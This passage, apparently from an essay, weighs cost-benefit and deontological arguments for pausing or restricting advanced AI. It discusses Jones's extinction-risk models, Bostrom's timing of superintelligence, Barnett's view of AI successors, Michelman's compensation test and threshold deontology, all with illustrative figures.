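Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. In the United States v is about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, g / δ is 10, so people should start the AI and run it until they are rich enough for v to reach 10. If the risk is 2 per cent, g / δ is 5, which is already below v, so they should never switch it on. Jones stresses that he made up both risk figures, but the example shows that a small disagreement about danger can reverse the decision.

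How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money stops making them better off, which economists represent with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If the AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, people should then run it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, extra money loses its value much faster. At the same yearly risk, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and have accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

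In the second model, the whole risk comes at once, and society should use the AI only if the risk is below a cut-off. Jones again assumes that the AI raises annual growth from 2 to 10 per cent, and considers the possibility that it also halves the death rate.

| How fast extra money loses value | Highest acceptable risk, growth only | Highest acceptable risk, growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
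| γ close to 1 | 35% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, there is a limit to how well off money can make anyone. When γ is 2, even infinite consumption raises the first figure only from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent. The benefit of longer lives has no such limit, because extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction would take away.

Developers' lost revenue during a pause, and even everyone's lost income, is a weak reason to accept a serious risk of extinction. Delayed cures are a much better objection to a pause, though a government could answer it by exempting medical systems, if it can tell which ones are safe.

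Jones compares using the AI with never using it, but a pause only postpones the benefits. He acknowledges that waiting for safer AI may be better than either. Houlden's post *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) added the option of pausing while safety improves. Its original table of optimal pauses contained a coding error. With the corrected code, published in August 2025, some pause is best in some cases. Jones's model also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Many people think extinction is much worse, and including that view in the model would lower his cut-offs.

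In his 2025 paper, Jones assumed that companies will build advanced AI and asked how much society should spend to make it safer. He reasoned that if a statistical life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the annual US output per person of about $85,000. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of output in response to a disease with a death rate of roughly 0.3 per cent.

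Jones then allows for the possibility that spending may not work well. In his main case, there is a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable risk. It is still best to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent.

Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he chose. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but in a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. That share depends on the ranges, so it isn't an estimate of how likely safety spending is to be pointless.

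A $50 billion pause would cost less than 0.2 per cent of a year's US output, which is tiny by Jones's standard. But his result depends on how much the spending reduces risk. A pause isn't worth even a small cost if researchers learn nothing during it and rivals carry on.

### Waiting in order to learn

A restriction can be worth having even when going ahead would pass a cost-benefit test. Suppose a new use of AI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. It will bring $100 billion over ten years if it is safe, and cause $500 billion of irreversible damage if it isn't. Going ahead now is worth $40 billion on average. Suppose also that a year of research would show whether it is safe. Waiting for the result forfeits $10 billion of benefits if the technology is safe, but avoids the damage if it isn't, so waiting is worth $81 billion on average.

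Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a model in which society learns about a technology's dangers while sectors of the economy adopt it. They found that adoption should start slowly and then speed up. Jones summarises the reason for delay as the fact that some of the damage can't be undone.

In the abstract of the published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman report that if a technology's potential damage is large and proportional to its productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. A more powerful technology brings larger benefits, but a mistake with it also does more damage, so it becomes more valuable to learn about the risks before adopting it. When a developer argues that its model is too powerful to delay, regulators may therefore see that power as a reason for delay.

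In this model, companies adopt AI too quickly if they don't bear all the damage they cause. A uniform rule helps but generally isn't enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the economists tentatively favoured slower deployment, perhaps through a tax on machine learning combined with limits for particular sectors. A compute limit is less targeted, since it can slow down both a hospital and a spam company.

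Gans (2024) describes the reason for waiting as a precautionary motive. That motive justifies waiting only if people learn something from it. Researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities in a laboratory, but some harms, such as the effects of chatbots on lonely teenagers, may appear only when millions of people use the product. For such harms, a limited release that officials can reverse may be better than a pause.

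### Future people and the discount rate

If the catastrophe in the $50 billion example would happen in 30 years, the result depends on the government's discount rate. At 1 per cent a year, the $100 billion benefit is worth about $74 billion today and the pause still passes the cost-benefit test. At 3 per cent, it is worth about $41 billion and the pause fails. Economists discount partly because future people will probably be richer and partly because some think later welfare counts for less. Many utilitarians reject the second reason, since a death seems equally bad whenever it happens.

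In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom gave full weight to everyone who might ever live. If people settle other galaxies, civilisation could last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would take up less than 1 per cent of that time. He concluded that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. By that standard, neither a developer's losses nor the deaths of people who would have lived longer without the delay could matter.

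Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that arguments of this kind would require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices, so democratic governments can't base policy on them. They argue that governments don't need such arguments, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. Jones's results are consistent with this. In his main case, which gave no weight to future people, the best level of spending was 15.8 per cent of output. Adding one future generation raised it to 29.5 per cent.

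Caring more about the future can also justify accepting more risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones also considered an AI that makes people infinitely rich at once, with γ at 2. When he lowered the discount rate, the highest acceptable risk fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. But if the AI also halved the death rate, lowering the discount rate raised the highest acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent. Longer lives would benefit every later generation and make the future population larger, and someone who barely discounts the future values those extra years highly.

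In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, should arrive if only people alive today count. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. If people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 if it arrives safely, launching it raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. If a safe launch adds only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

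Maximising average lifespan can produce strange results, and the first figure is an example. A policy that was certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would score the same as a 96 per cent chance of killing everybody, and both would score better than leaving things as they are. Few people would accept either. Bostrom doesn't treat the result as a policy recommendation, and he also considers people who dislike gambling with the years they already have. Unlike the heart patient, who consents to surgery, most people haven't been asked whether they accept the risk.

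*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following optimal delays if safety research lowers the remaining risk by 10 per cent a year.

| Risk of killing everyone if launched today | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3% discount rate, and life afterwards is twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No delay |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
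| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |

In the 20 per cent row, research cuts the risk from 20 to 18 per cent in the first year. In Bostrom's model, 2.5 per cent of people die in that year, and four fifths of them would have survived a launch, so waiting also loses about 2 points. The gain from waiting is barely larger than the loss, so a delay of eight months is enough. Discounting lengthens the delay because the extra centuries of life lie mostly in the distant future. But if life after the launch is much better, impatient people want it sooner, which shortens the delay.

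However, the model seems to overstate the loss from a short pause. Bostrom chose 2.5 per cent because people would live another 40 years on average if the annual death rate stayed at that level. But his figure of 170,000 deaths a day means that only about 0.8 per cent of people die each year, since most people alive now will die much later, in old age. At that rate, the loss from the first year of waiting in the 20 per cent case would be about 0.6 points instead of 2, and the best delay would last years instead of months.

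Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after an advanced system is built, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore favours moving quickly at first, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If he is right, a pause before deployment is more valuable than an equally long one before training. A pause at that stage is awkward for developers because they have spent the most money and are most impatient to sell.

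The right launch time also differs from person to person. Old, sick and very poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch suits them better than it suits someone young and comfortable. Bostrom notes that a theory giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the delay. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

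### Would it matter if AIs replaced us?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, thinks the usual case for delaying AI isn't utilitarian. He says its supporters argue that extinction would destroy an enormous future, that a delay lowers the risk of extinction, and that this outweighs any loss to people alive today. Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid, which would leave nothing behind. But if AIs killed or displaced humans, they might build a flourishing civilisation of their own. Utilitarians count welfare in any being that can have it, so they would have to show that the AIs' future would be worse than ours. Barnett argues that without such evidence, the case for delay relies on a preference for the human species.

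He agrees that a takeover would be a disaster for the people it killed. But if the argument is about people alive now, delay also hurts them. He calculates that about 680 million people, or 8.3 per cent of the world's population, would die during a ten-year pause. If the pause cut the risk of extinction from 2 to 1 per cent, it would do living people far more harm than good.

That calculation assumes that AI would otherwise have prevented every one of those deaths, starting on the first day, so a pause has to lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points a year to break even. If AI would have prevented a tenth of the deaths, the figure falls to 0.08 points. Some of Barnett's critics expect a pause to lower the risk by at least one point a year, which is more than enough to break even on his assumption.

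Other critics of the argument about AI civilisation object that AIs might not be conscious, in which case a universe full of them would contain no welfare. Barnett answers that several leading theories of consciousness suggest future AIs could be conscious, and that supporters of delay rarely argue otherwise in detail. A second objection is that AIs willing to seize power by force are unlikely to create a good future. This is plausible, but it is a guess about systems that don't yet exist.

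A third reply uses a different version of utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy preferences. Most people alive want humanity to continue, and AIs that nobody has built don't want anything. Barnett doubts that this human preference is strong. He thinks most people would rather have a hundred good years followed by the peaceful end of humanity than two terrible years followed by a painful death and a new human population. He is probably right about that choice, but it shows only that people care more about avoiding agony than about the species, not that they care little about the species.

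Barnett says that our ignorance about AI values supports delay no more than it supports going ahead. But the two mistakes aren't equally easy to correct. People who wait and then discover that AIs would make excellent successors can still build them, but nobody can go back if AIs replace humanity and create a worse world. The argument that irreversible damage justifies waiting to learn therefore applies here too, even without any preference for humans, and it supports a delay long enough to study the question. Barnett's strongest answer is a practical worry that governments would extend a temporary pause indefinitely and would need intrusive surveillance to enforce it.

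So a utilitarian case for delay is possible, but it needs evidence that waiting will make AI safer or teach people something, not only a belief that human extinction is uniquely bad.

### Can welfare justify rights?

A theory that values only welfare can still recommend that governments respect rights. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that to have a right is to have something society ought to protect, and that it ought to do so for the sake of general utility. He thought security was especially important, because people can't plan or enjoy anything if someone stronger may take it away at any moment.

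Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives developers limited support, because it treats trade as a social act that society may regulate and defends free trade on the grounds that it produces cheap and good products. Mill says that limits on selling poisons interfere with the liberty of the buyer, not the seller. He would let people buy poison but have the seller record the buyer's name and purpose. On this view, June's shutdown restricted the liberty of Fable 5's users rather than its developer, and checking who the users are would be better than banning the product.

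Rule utilitarians judge acts by rules, and choose the rules that would do the most good if people generally followed them. One rule might let officials stop any model when they think this would do more good than harm. A second might also require them to give reasons and hear the developer, except in an emergency. The second rule is likely to do more good, even though it will sometimes delay a needed restriction, because officials misread evidence and sometimes punish their critics. Under the first rule, developers who feared sudden shutdowns might also stop telling the government about dangers they had found. The first rule would be better if officials never made mistakes.

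The philosopher J. J. C. Smart dismissed this kind of reasoning as rule worship. He asked why anyone who cares about welfare should obey a rule in a case where breaking it would clearly do more good. One answer is that officials who feel certain they face such a case are often wrong. Another is that good rules can include exceptions for disasters. Still, a right that depends on welfare lasts only as long as the evidence supports it. If a study showed that hearings did more harm than good, a rule utilitarian would have to abolish them.

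### Michelman's test for compensation

In *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967), the legal scholar Frank Michelman used welfare to assess when a government should compensate property owners it harms for the public good. He compared two costs.

Demoralisation costs are the harm from not compensating people who lose out. They include the distress of those people and their sympathisers, and lost production, since people who see an uncompensated loss may invest less in case they are next. Settlement costs are the time, effort and resources needed to arrange compensation. The government must work out who lost what, and also deal with other claims that it can't easily distinguish from the original ones. The compensation itself isn't a settlement cost, because it is a transfer.

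A government can avoid either cost by accepting the other, so it should choose the smaller. It should pay if settlement costs are lower than demoralisation costs. And it should go ahead with the measure at all only if

benefits − losses > the smaller of the two costs

Here are three shutdowns, again with illustrative numbers.

| Shutdown | Benefits minus losses | Demoralisation costs | Settlement costs | Result |
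|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model fails a safety test that the law announced in advance | $20 billion | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | Shut it down, don't pay |
| Officials stop a model on good evidence that later proves wrong | $20 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | Shut it down and pay |
| Officials single out one model without giving reasons, while similar ones stay on sale | $0.5 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | Don't shut it down |

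In the first case, other developers can avoid a shutdown by passing the test, so they have little reason to invest less. In the second, they could do everything right and still lose a product, so payment reassures them. The third shutdown is a mistake because the damage to everyone's confidence outweighs its direct benefits. Michelman's test thus gives a welfare-based reason to object to arbitrary orders without assuming that developers have any right against them.

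The suspension of Fable 5 was an unpublished order against a single company, so it resembles the third case in some ways, though its short duration limits the demoralisation. Evidence from medicine suggests that investors react to legal uncertainty. Gans cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability.

Compensating Anthropic wouldn't have been simple either. Fable had been on sale for only three days when the order came, so there was little sales history to estimate the loss from. British hospitals and other customers could have brought similar claims. After a permanent shutdown, a court would have to guess how much a model would have earned before a better one replaced it. High settlement costs count against compensation under Michelman's test, although the difficulty of measuring the developer's loss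 doesn't make it any smaller.

Compensation can also encourage recklessness. Louis Kaplow argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) that compensating investors when the law changes leads them to ignore the risk of change. If a developer knew that taxpayers would refund the cost of any model too dangerous to sell, it would have less reason to build a safe one. A government can often reduce demoralisation more cheaply by giving notice, reasons and a prompt hearing than by paying compensation.

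The test seems to favour a government that keeps its orders secret, because people can't be demoralised by something they never hear about. Michelman could reply that secrets leak, and that a public which suspects hidden shutdowns will be more anxious than one that reads about real ones. But the company has a complaint even if the secret never gets out. Developers who lose a product to an arbitrary order are indignant because they believe that officials have wronged them. Michelman can count the harm that follows from this belief, but the harm doesn't show whether the belief is true.

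## How much harm must a restriction prevent to override a right?

A restriction that infringes a developer's right needs a stronger justification than passing an ordinary cost-benefit test. Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, disagree about how much stronger. Absolutists think no amount of prevented harm can justify infringing certain rights. Threshold deontologists think small or moderate benefits can't justify infringing a right, but preventing a great enough harm can.

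### Absolutism and the dam

Absolutists can care about consequences, but they must let a disaster happen if every way of preventing it infringes an absolute right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Few people would say that a right to sell software is absolute in this sense. The philosophical debate is mostly about killing and torture, where absolutism is most plausible, and if it fails there, it can hardly protect a company's right to sell its products.

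The usual objection imagines a hidden nuclear bomb that will kill a million people unless somebody tortures one innocent person. The legal philosopher Michael Moore declared himself a threshold deontologist in a 1989 article on torture. As Alexander (2000) explains in *Deontology at the Threshold*, Moore meant that nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others from torture or death, even if that would reduce total suffering, but that torture becomes permissible, and perhaps required, if it can save enough people. On this view, averting something horrible is more likely to justify torture than making people quite well off.

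Moore compared the threshold to the top of a dam, where rising water has no effect downstream until it spills over. He set it very high, writing that almost all the real decisions an interrogator faces, and perhaps all of them, would fall below it (quoted in Cook 2017, *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*). Thomas Nagel suggested a threshold of fifty lives for deliberately killing one innocent person.

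### Why fifty lives and not forty-nine?

Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless you murder someone else. With one hostage, most threshold deontologists would tell you to refuse. With 400, they would say you may commit the murder. So the murder seems to become right at some number in between. But nobody can give a reason for choosing one number over the next, and the difference between right and wrong shouldn't be arbitrary.

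Ellis argues that there is no common scale for weighing the wrongness of an act against its good results. Deontologists think murder is wrong in itself, while the case for committing it here rests entirely on results. He contrasts this with a driver who breaks the speed limit to get a heart attack patient to hospital. The speed limit and the drive are both meant to protect life and limb, so people who disagree about how fast the driver may go at least know what to compare. Ellis rejects the idea that a wise person could judge where the threshold lies, because judgement needs a basis for comparison.

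Many people reply that the threshold is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are clearly bald. In the same way, killing one person to save two could be clearly wrong and killing one to save 400 clearly right, with no sharp line between them. Ellis accepts that the change might be gradual, but still asks why it happens between 50 and 60 lives instead of between 7 and 20. People settle where red shades into orange by agreeing on how to use the words, but they can't settle a moral boundary that way, because a person has to be able to say that everyone else is wrong about it.

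Cook thinks agreement can do more to set the threshold than Ellis allows. He replaces the sharp threshold with a range. If the range for killing ran from 50 to 100 lives, killing one person would be forbidden to save fewer than 50, optional to save 50 to 100, and required to save more than 100. To find the range, he would collect people's considered judgements about many cases and roughly average them. He thinks this isn't arbitrary, because threshold deontology is supposed to describe common-sense morality.

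Cook's method at least gives researchers something to measure. But he lets each culture have its own thresholds, which is awkward for a danger that crosses borders. Suppose Americans would accept a higher risk than Kenyans before overriding a developer's rights, and a catastrophe would kill people in both countries. An average of American opinion would give Kenyans little reason to accept the American threshold.

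Moore (2018) later answered the complaint that thresholds are an ad hoc device for avoiding embarrassing examples, arguing in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* that the more stringent obligation prevails both below the threshold and above it. If the duty not to torture defeats the duty to rescue two people because it is more stringent, it can lose to the duty to rescue a million for the same kind of reason. This makes the threshold seem less ad hoc, but it doesn't give a number for it. As Moore recognises, the argument also needs an account of stringency that doesn't already assume which obligation prevails.

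Ellis proposes modeling morality on law. A statute's aim sets a reasonable range, and lawmakers can pick a point within it arbitrarily. Few deontologists will accept this as a theory of morality, since it gives up the idea that some acts are wrong in themselves. The approach works much better for safety rules. A legislature that lets officials halt training above a certain level of risk has to set a figure, and a developer who knows the figure in advance isn't wronged merely because a slightly different one would have been just as reasonable.

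### Hostages near the line

Alexander thinks that even if everyone agreed on a number, the theory would give strange results near it. In his examples, which Cook quotes, police may torture an innocent person only if at least 100 lives are at stake.

Suppose that torturing an innocent person is justified only if it saves at least 100 people. A terrorist has hidden 100 hostages with bombs, and the police begin torturing his innocent mother to make him reveal where they are. After he gives up the location of one hostage, only 99 are still in danger, so it seems that the police have to stop, even though they will have tortured someone to save a single life. Cook replies that they should continue, because the torture is justified throughout by the 100 people the whole process will save. If the terrorist was only ever going to reveal 50 locations, the torture was never justified.

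A pause in training could run into the same problem. Suppose that a six-month pause costs $10 billion a month and prevents $140 billion of expected harm, and that the threshold requires a net benefit of more than $75 billion. The pause passes, with a net benefit of $80 billion. Suppose the first month then prevents $30 billion of the expected harm. The remaining five months would cost $50 billion and prevent $110 billion of harm, a net benefit of only $60 billion. A regulator who applied the threshold afresh would have to end the pause because it had already prevented some of the harm. Cook's answer seems right here, provided that the evidence hasn't changed. If officials learn that the danger was smaller than they thought, they have to reconsider.

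In another example, the terrorist has only 99 hostages. The police lure a man in a wheelchair close to the bomb, which brings the number in danger to 100, and then save everyone by torturing the mother. The man may even be better off, since he was already at some risk of injury, but Cook thinks luring him is wrong because it uses him as a means to torturing somebody else. Regulators could face a milder temptation of this kind. If they are allowed to withdraw a model only after it endangers enough people, they might let it spread until it does. A sensible rule would not count danger that officials could easily have prevented earlier.

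Alexander also considers a case in which the police torture both the terrorist's brother and his sister when the threshold allows torturing only one. It is unclear which of them the police have wronged. Similarly, if a government needs one data centre to fight a dangerous system but takes one from each of two companies, neither company can show that its own was the unnecessary one. But both can fairly complain that the government could have taken half the capacity of each instead. Commercial burdens are usually easier to divide than torture, which makes this puzzle less troubling for AI restrictions.

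### Adding a threshold to cost-benefit analysis

The legal scholars Zamir and Medina (2010), in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, propose keeping the methods of economics while adding moral constraints to them. They would use a mathematical formula, a threshold function, to decide whether an act that infringes a constraint is permissible. An additive rule requires

benefit − cost > K

where K is a fixed amount. A multiplicative rule requires

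benefit > m × cost

where m is a number greater than 1.

The pause in the earlier cost-benefit example costs $50 billion and lowers the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, a reduction worth $100 billion. If we set K at an illustrative $75 billion, the additive rule forbids the pause because its net benefit is only $50 billion. If we set m at an illustrative 1.5, the multiplicative rule permits the pause because its $100 billion benefit is more than 1.5 times its cost, or $75 billion.

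Each 0.01-point reduction in risk is worth $10 billion. Under the additive rule, the benefit must exceed $50 billion + $75 billion = $125 billion, so the pause must cut the risk by more than 0.125 points. Under the multiplicative rule, the benefit must exceed 1.5 × $50 billion = $75 billion, so the pause must cut the risk by more than 0.075 points. Without a threshold, the pause breaks even at 0.05 points. The gap between the two rules depends heavily on how much the pause costs.

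| Cost of the pause | Cut in risk needed, no threshold | Additive rule, K = $75 billion | Multiplicative rule, m = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.001 points | 0.076 points | 0.0015 points |
| $50 billion | 0.05 points | 0.125 points | 0.075 points |
| $150 billion | 0.15 points | 0.225 points | 0.225 points |
| $500 billion | 0.5 points | 0.575 points | 0.75 points |

Under the additive rule, even a pause that costs a company almost nothing has to prevent about 7,500 expected deaths. That threshold is absurd for a brief delay in sales, but it makes more sense for a right whose importance has little to do with money, such as a company's right not to be punished for criticising officials. The multiplicative rule can protect such rights too little. If officials deny a company a hearing and it loses nothing as a result, the rule gives the right to a hearing no protection, because any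 multiple of zero is zero. A rule that used both K and m could avoid these extremes.

It also matters which losses the threshold applies to. Suppose a right protects only $20 billion of the $50 billion, and the rest is ordinary welfare losses. It then seems reasonable to multiply only the protected part by 1.5. The benefit has to exceed 1.5 × $20 billion + $30 billion = $60 billion, so a cut of just over 0.06 points is enough.

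Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, doubts that any such formula can match our moral judgements. Someone might think it right to kill ten innocent people only if this saved 10,000, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. By that standard, it would be wrong to kill 10 million people with an atomic bomb to save the human race of 7 billion, because this would save only 700 people for each person killed. Wonnell thinks these are separate moral issues that no single ratio can settle. He also doubts that a formula fits what following a rule is like, since a person who recalculates before keeping each promise isn't treating promises as binding in the usual way.

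Third, Wonnell asks whether a constraint should yield when everyone would expect to gain from suspending it. AI companies might all agree in advance to a rule allowing emergency pauses, since a disaster caused by one of them would hurt the others. But he warns against letting officials violate constraints on the theory that people would have waived them earlier. An actual agreement among developers would be much better evidence than an imagined one.

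Wonnell also disagrees with Zamir and Medina about governments. Their chapter *Private and public morality* rejects the view that lawmakers should look only at consequences even if individuals have to respect constraints. Ordinary morality also includes options, which are permissions to do less than the best, such as spending money on a holiday instead of giving it away. Zamir and Medina apply constraints but not options to governments, and Wonnell questions that difference. A government without options has to impose every pause that passes the threshold, while one with options may sometimes decline.

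His last criticism, and the most serious for AI policy, is that officials could easily abuse threshold functions, because they choose which act counts as the constrained one and how much benefit overrides the constraint. An official who likes a pause can say the constrained act is the developer endangering the public, while one who dislikes it can say it is the government interfering with trade. In the example, raising K from $49 billion to $51 billion is enough to make the pause fail. Officials can also manipulate an ordinary cost-benefit test, since they have to estimate probabilities and put a value on lives, but a threshold adds one more number to argue about. Setting that number in a statute, before anyone knows which company it will affect, would remove some of the temptation.

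### Should commercial rights have lower thresholds?

Some threshold deontologists use a sliding scale, on which a more serious wrong needs a stronger justification. In the encyclopedia's example, stepping on a snail needs less justification than stepping on a baby. Cook similarly thinks that lying to save a few lives might be permissible when murdering to save them would not be.

Using one threshold for every right would work badly. If m were 1.5 for killing, a surgeon would be allowed to kill a healthy patient to give organs to five dying ones, since five is more than 1.5. If m were 50 for commercial rights, roughly Nagel's figure for killing, the $50 billion pause would need a benefit of more than $2.5 trillion. The pause would have to cut the risk by more than 2.5 percentage points, but the whole risk in the example is 1 per cent. Officials could not order the pause even if it removed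 the danger entirely and prevented 100,000 expected deaths.

Other reasons for a lower threshold for overriding commercial interests don't depend on multiplying anything. A government can at least roughly compensate a company for lost revenue, but it can't compensate someone who has died. A large company's loss is usually spread over many shareholders, while a torture victim bears all the pain alone. And a restriction that removes a danger treats the developer differently from how a torturer treats a victim.

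Some deontologists base rights on a principle that forbids using someone's body, labour or talents without consent as a means of producing good results. A surgeon who takes a patient's organs without consent to save others uses the patient in this way. A pause doesn't use the developer, because the public would be just as safe if the company had never existed. On this account, officials may therefore judge a pause by its consequences. If they seize a model to run it themselves, they do use the developer's work, and the principle applies. A follower of Nozick who counts property among a person's protected rights would still object to both the pause and the seizure.

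Such a Nozickian would first deny that commercial rights are minor. If taking the results of people's labour is like taking hours of their time, a $50 billion loss is a great many hours. He might add that a low threshold makes the right almost worthless, because if officials may override it whenever the benefits are one and a half times the costs, they can justify much existing economic regulation. It would not help to reply that governments are special, because Nozick held that what people may do to one another also limits what they may do through a state.

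In a remark that Ellis quotes, Nozick said that he hadn't imagined rights giving way smoothly, either, and compared the transition to the sudden changes described by mathematical "catastrophe theory". This suggests that a right holds against ordinary benefits and gives way only when the stakes are disastrous.

But a high threshold matters only when the developer isn't violating anybody's rights, as when criminals might misuse a carefully protected model, or when the government needs an innocent company's data centre. In those cases, the comparison with forced labour seems exaggerated. A pause leaves engineers free to work on something else, whereas a forced labourer has no such choice. Nozick's worry about regulation is a good reason to require more than a small net benefit, but it doesn't support a threshold anywhere near the one for killing. (Whether most people would place the thresholds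 this way is something experiments can test.)

A theoretical problem with a sliding scale, the encyclopedia suggests, is that it may give exactly the same verdicts as a kind of consequentialism that gives extra weight to one's own wrongdoing. Saul Smilansky goes further and argues that anyone who lets consequences override constraints holds a mixed view and shouldn't be called a deontologist. Cook answers that an overridden constraint still has moral force, so someone who rightly tortures one innocent person to save a city from torture still owes the victim an apology, much as the hiker still owes the cabin's owner.

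Thresholds can also apply to moral permissions. Morality normally lets people pursue their own projects even when they could do more good otherwise, but Moore and others think this permission ends when enough is at stake. If so, a company may be morally required to pause training even if no law requires it to and continuing would violate nobody's rights.

### Expected harm and actual harm

The pause in the example has a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving anybody. If the threshold applied to the harm a restriction actually prevents, the pause would nearly always be unjustified. Officials would probably never find out whether it was justified, because when no catastrophe follows a pause, it is very hard to tell whether one would have happened without it.

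Philosophers deal with this by separating two senses of "ought". What someone ought to do depends on the facts in the objective sense and on their evidence in the subjective sense. Officials, like the hiker who hears a forecast of a deadly storm, can only act on their evidence, so they have to apply the threshold to expected harm.

Considering only expected harm may still be too permissive, since even a minute chance of extinction amounts to several expected deaths, and few people would kill somebody to prevent it. Nagel thought that the reasons for breaking an absolute restriction should be "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". This standard is convincing for killing, but for a pause it would rule out almost every precaution, since by the time anyone is extremely certain of a catastrophe, it is probably too late to act. The required certainty, like the required amount of harm,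 should therefore vary with the right. Overriding a strong right might require both a large harm and good evidence that it is coming, while a well-supported suspicion of harm could be enough to override a weaker one.

### Two skiers

Officials may also be unsure whether they are infringing a right at all. If running a model violates other people's rights, its developer has no right to continue, but stopping a harmless model may wrong the developer.

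This kind of uncertainty is especially difficult for absolutists. Forbidding every act that *might* break an absolute rule would bring back the paralysis problem, but permitting every act that might be innocent would leave almost nothing forbidden. So they may say that an act is permissible if the chance of breaking the rule is low enough. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* sets out a problem that Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised for this answer.

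Two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. Under your moral theory, you should shoot a skier who is trying to kill people but never one who is unaware of the danger, and you don't know which they are. Suppose you may shoot if the chance that a skier is innocent is no more than 10 per cent, and each skier independently has a 9 per cent chance of being innocent. Your theory then seems to permit each shot but forbid taking both, because shooting both carries about a 17 per cent chance of killing at least one innocent person, which is over the limit.

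A regulator with ten suspicious models would face the same difficulty. If each has a 9 per cent chance of being harmless, stopping all ten has a 61 per cent chance of wronging at least one developer. A threshold deontologist can accept this more easily than an absolutist, because the threshold view lets officials weigh wrongly stopping one harmless model in ten against the harm that the other nine would have done.

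Tarsney tries to give absolutists a limit that isn't arbitrary. Suppose you have a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Going to the game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5. If promises bind absolutely, keeping one is better than any amount of enjoyment and breaking one is worse than any amount of boredom.

| | You promised (50% likely) | You didn't promise (50% likely) |
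|---|---|---|
| Help paint | Best possible | 5 |
| Go to the game | Worst possible | 20 |

Painting is certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a 50 per cent chance of that. Both have a 50 per cent chance of being worth at least 20. Painting also has a 50 per cent chance of the best possible result, which the game cannot produce. So painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. Economists call this stochastic dominance, and choosing a dominated option is very hard to justify. If the chance that you promised falls to 49 per cent, the game becomes slightly more likely than painting to be worth at least 20, and painting no longer dominates. The 50 per cent limit follows from the structure of the choice, so nobody has to pick a number.

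The same reasoning applies if you remember the promise but made it under heavy painkillers and aren't sure that it counts, so it covers uncertainty about morality as well as facts. The limit can also change. For example, the limit drops to 40 per cent if there is a one-in-three chance that your team will lose and spoil the afternoon.

A limit of 50 per cent is far too generous for serious wrongs, since a judge shouldn't sentence a defendant who has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. Tarsney replies that dominance is only a minimum requirement, which absolutists can add to, but he admits that they will struggle to explain why graver wrongs need more caution.

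Tarsney's argument also requires one option to be clearly permissible. A developer deciding whether to release a risky model usually has such an option, because it can wait. Under his rule, it shouldn't release the model if doing so would more likely than not violate an absolute right, whatever the profit. The rule is less useful to governments, because officials often have no clearly permissible option. They may wrong the developer if they block the release, or fail in a duty to protect the public if they allow it.

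### Can small risks add up to a threshold?

Suppose there are 200 models, and stopping any one of them costs $0.5 billion and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, a reduction worth $1 billion. Under the multiplicative rule, with m at 1.5, officials may stop each model because the $1 billion benefit is more than 1.5 times the cost, or $0.75 billion. Grouping the models doesn't change this result. Under the additive rule, with K at $75 billion, officials may not stop any single model because the net benefit is $0.5 billion. They may stop all 200 with one law, though, because its net benefit would be $100 billion.

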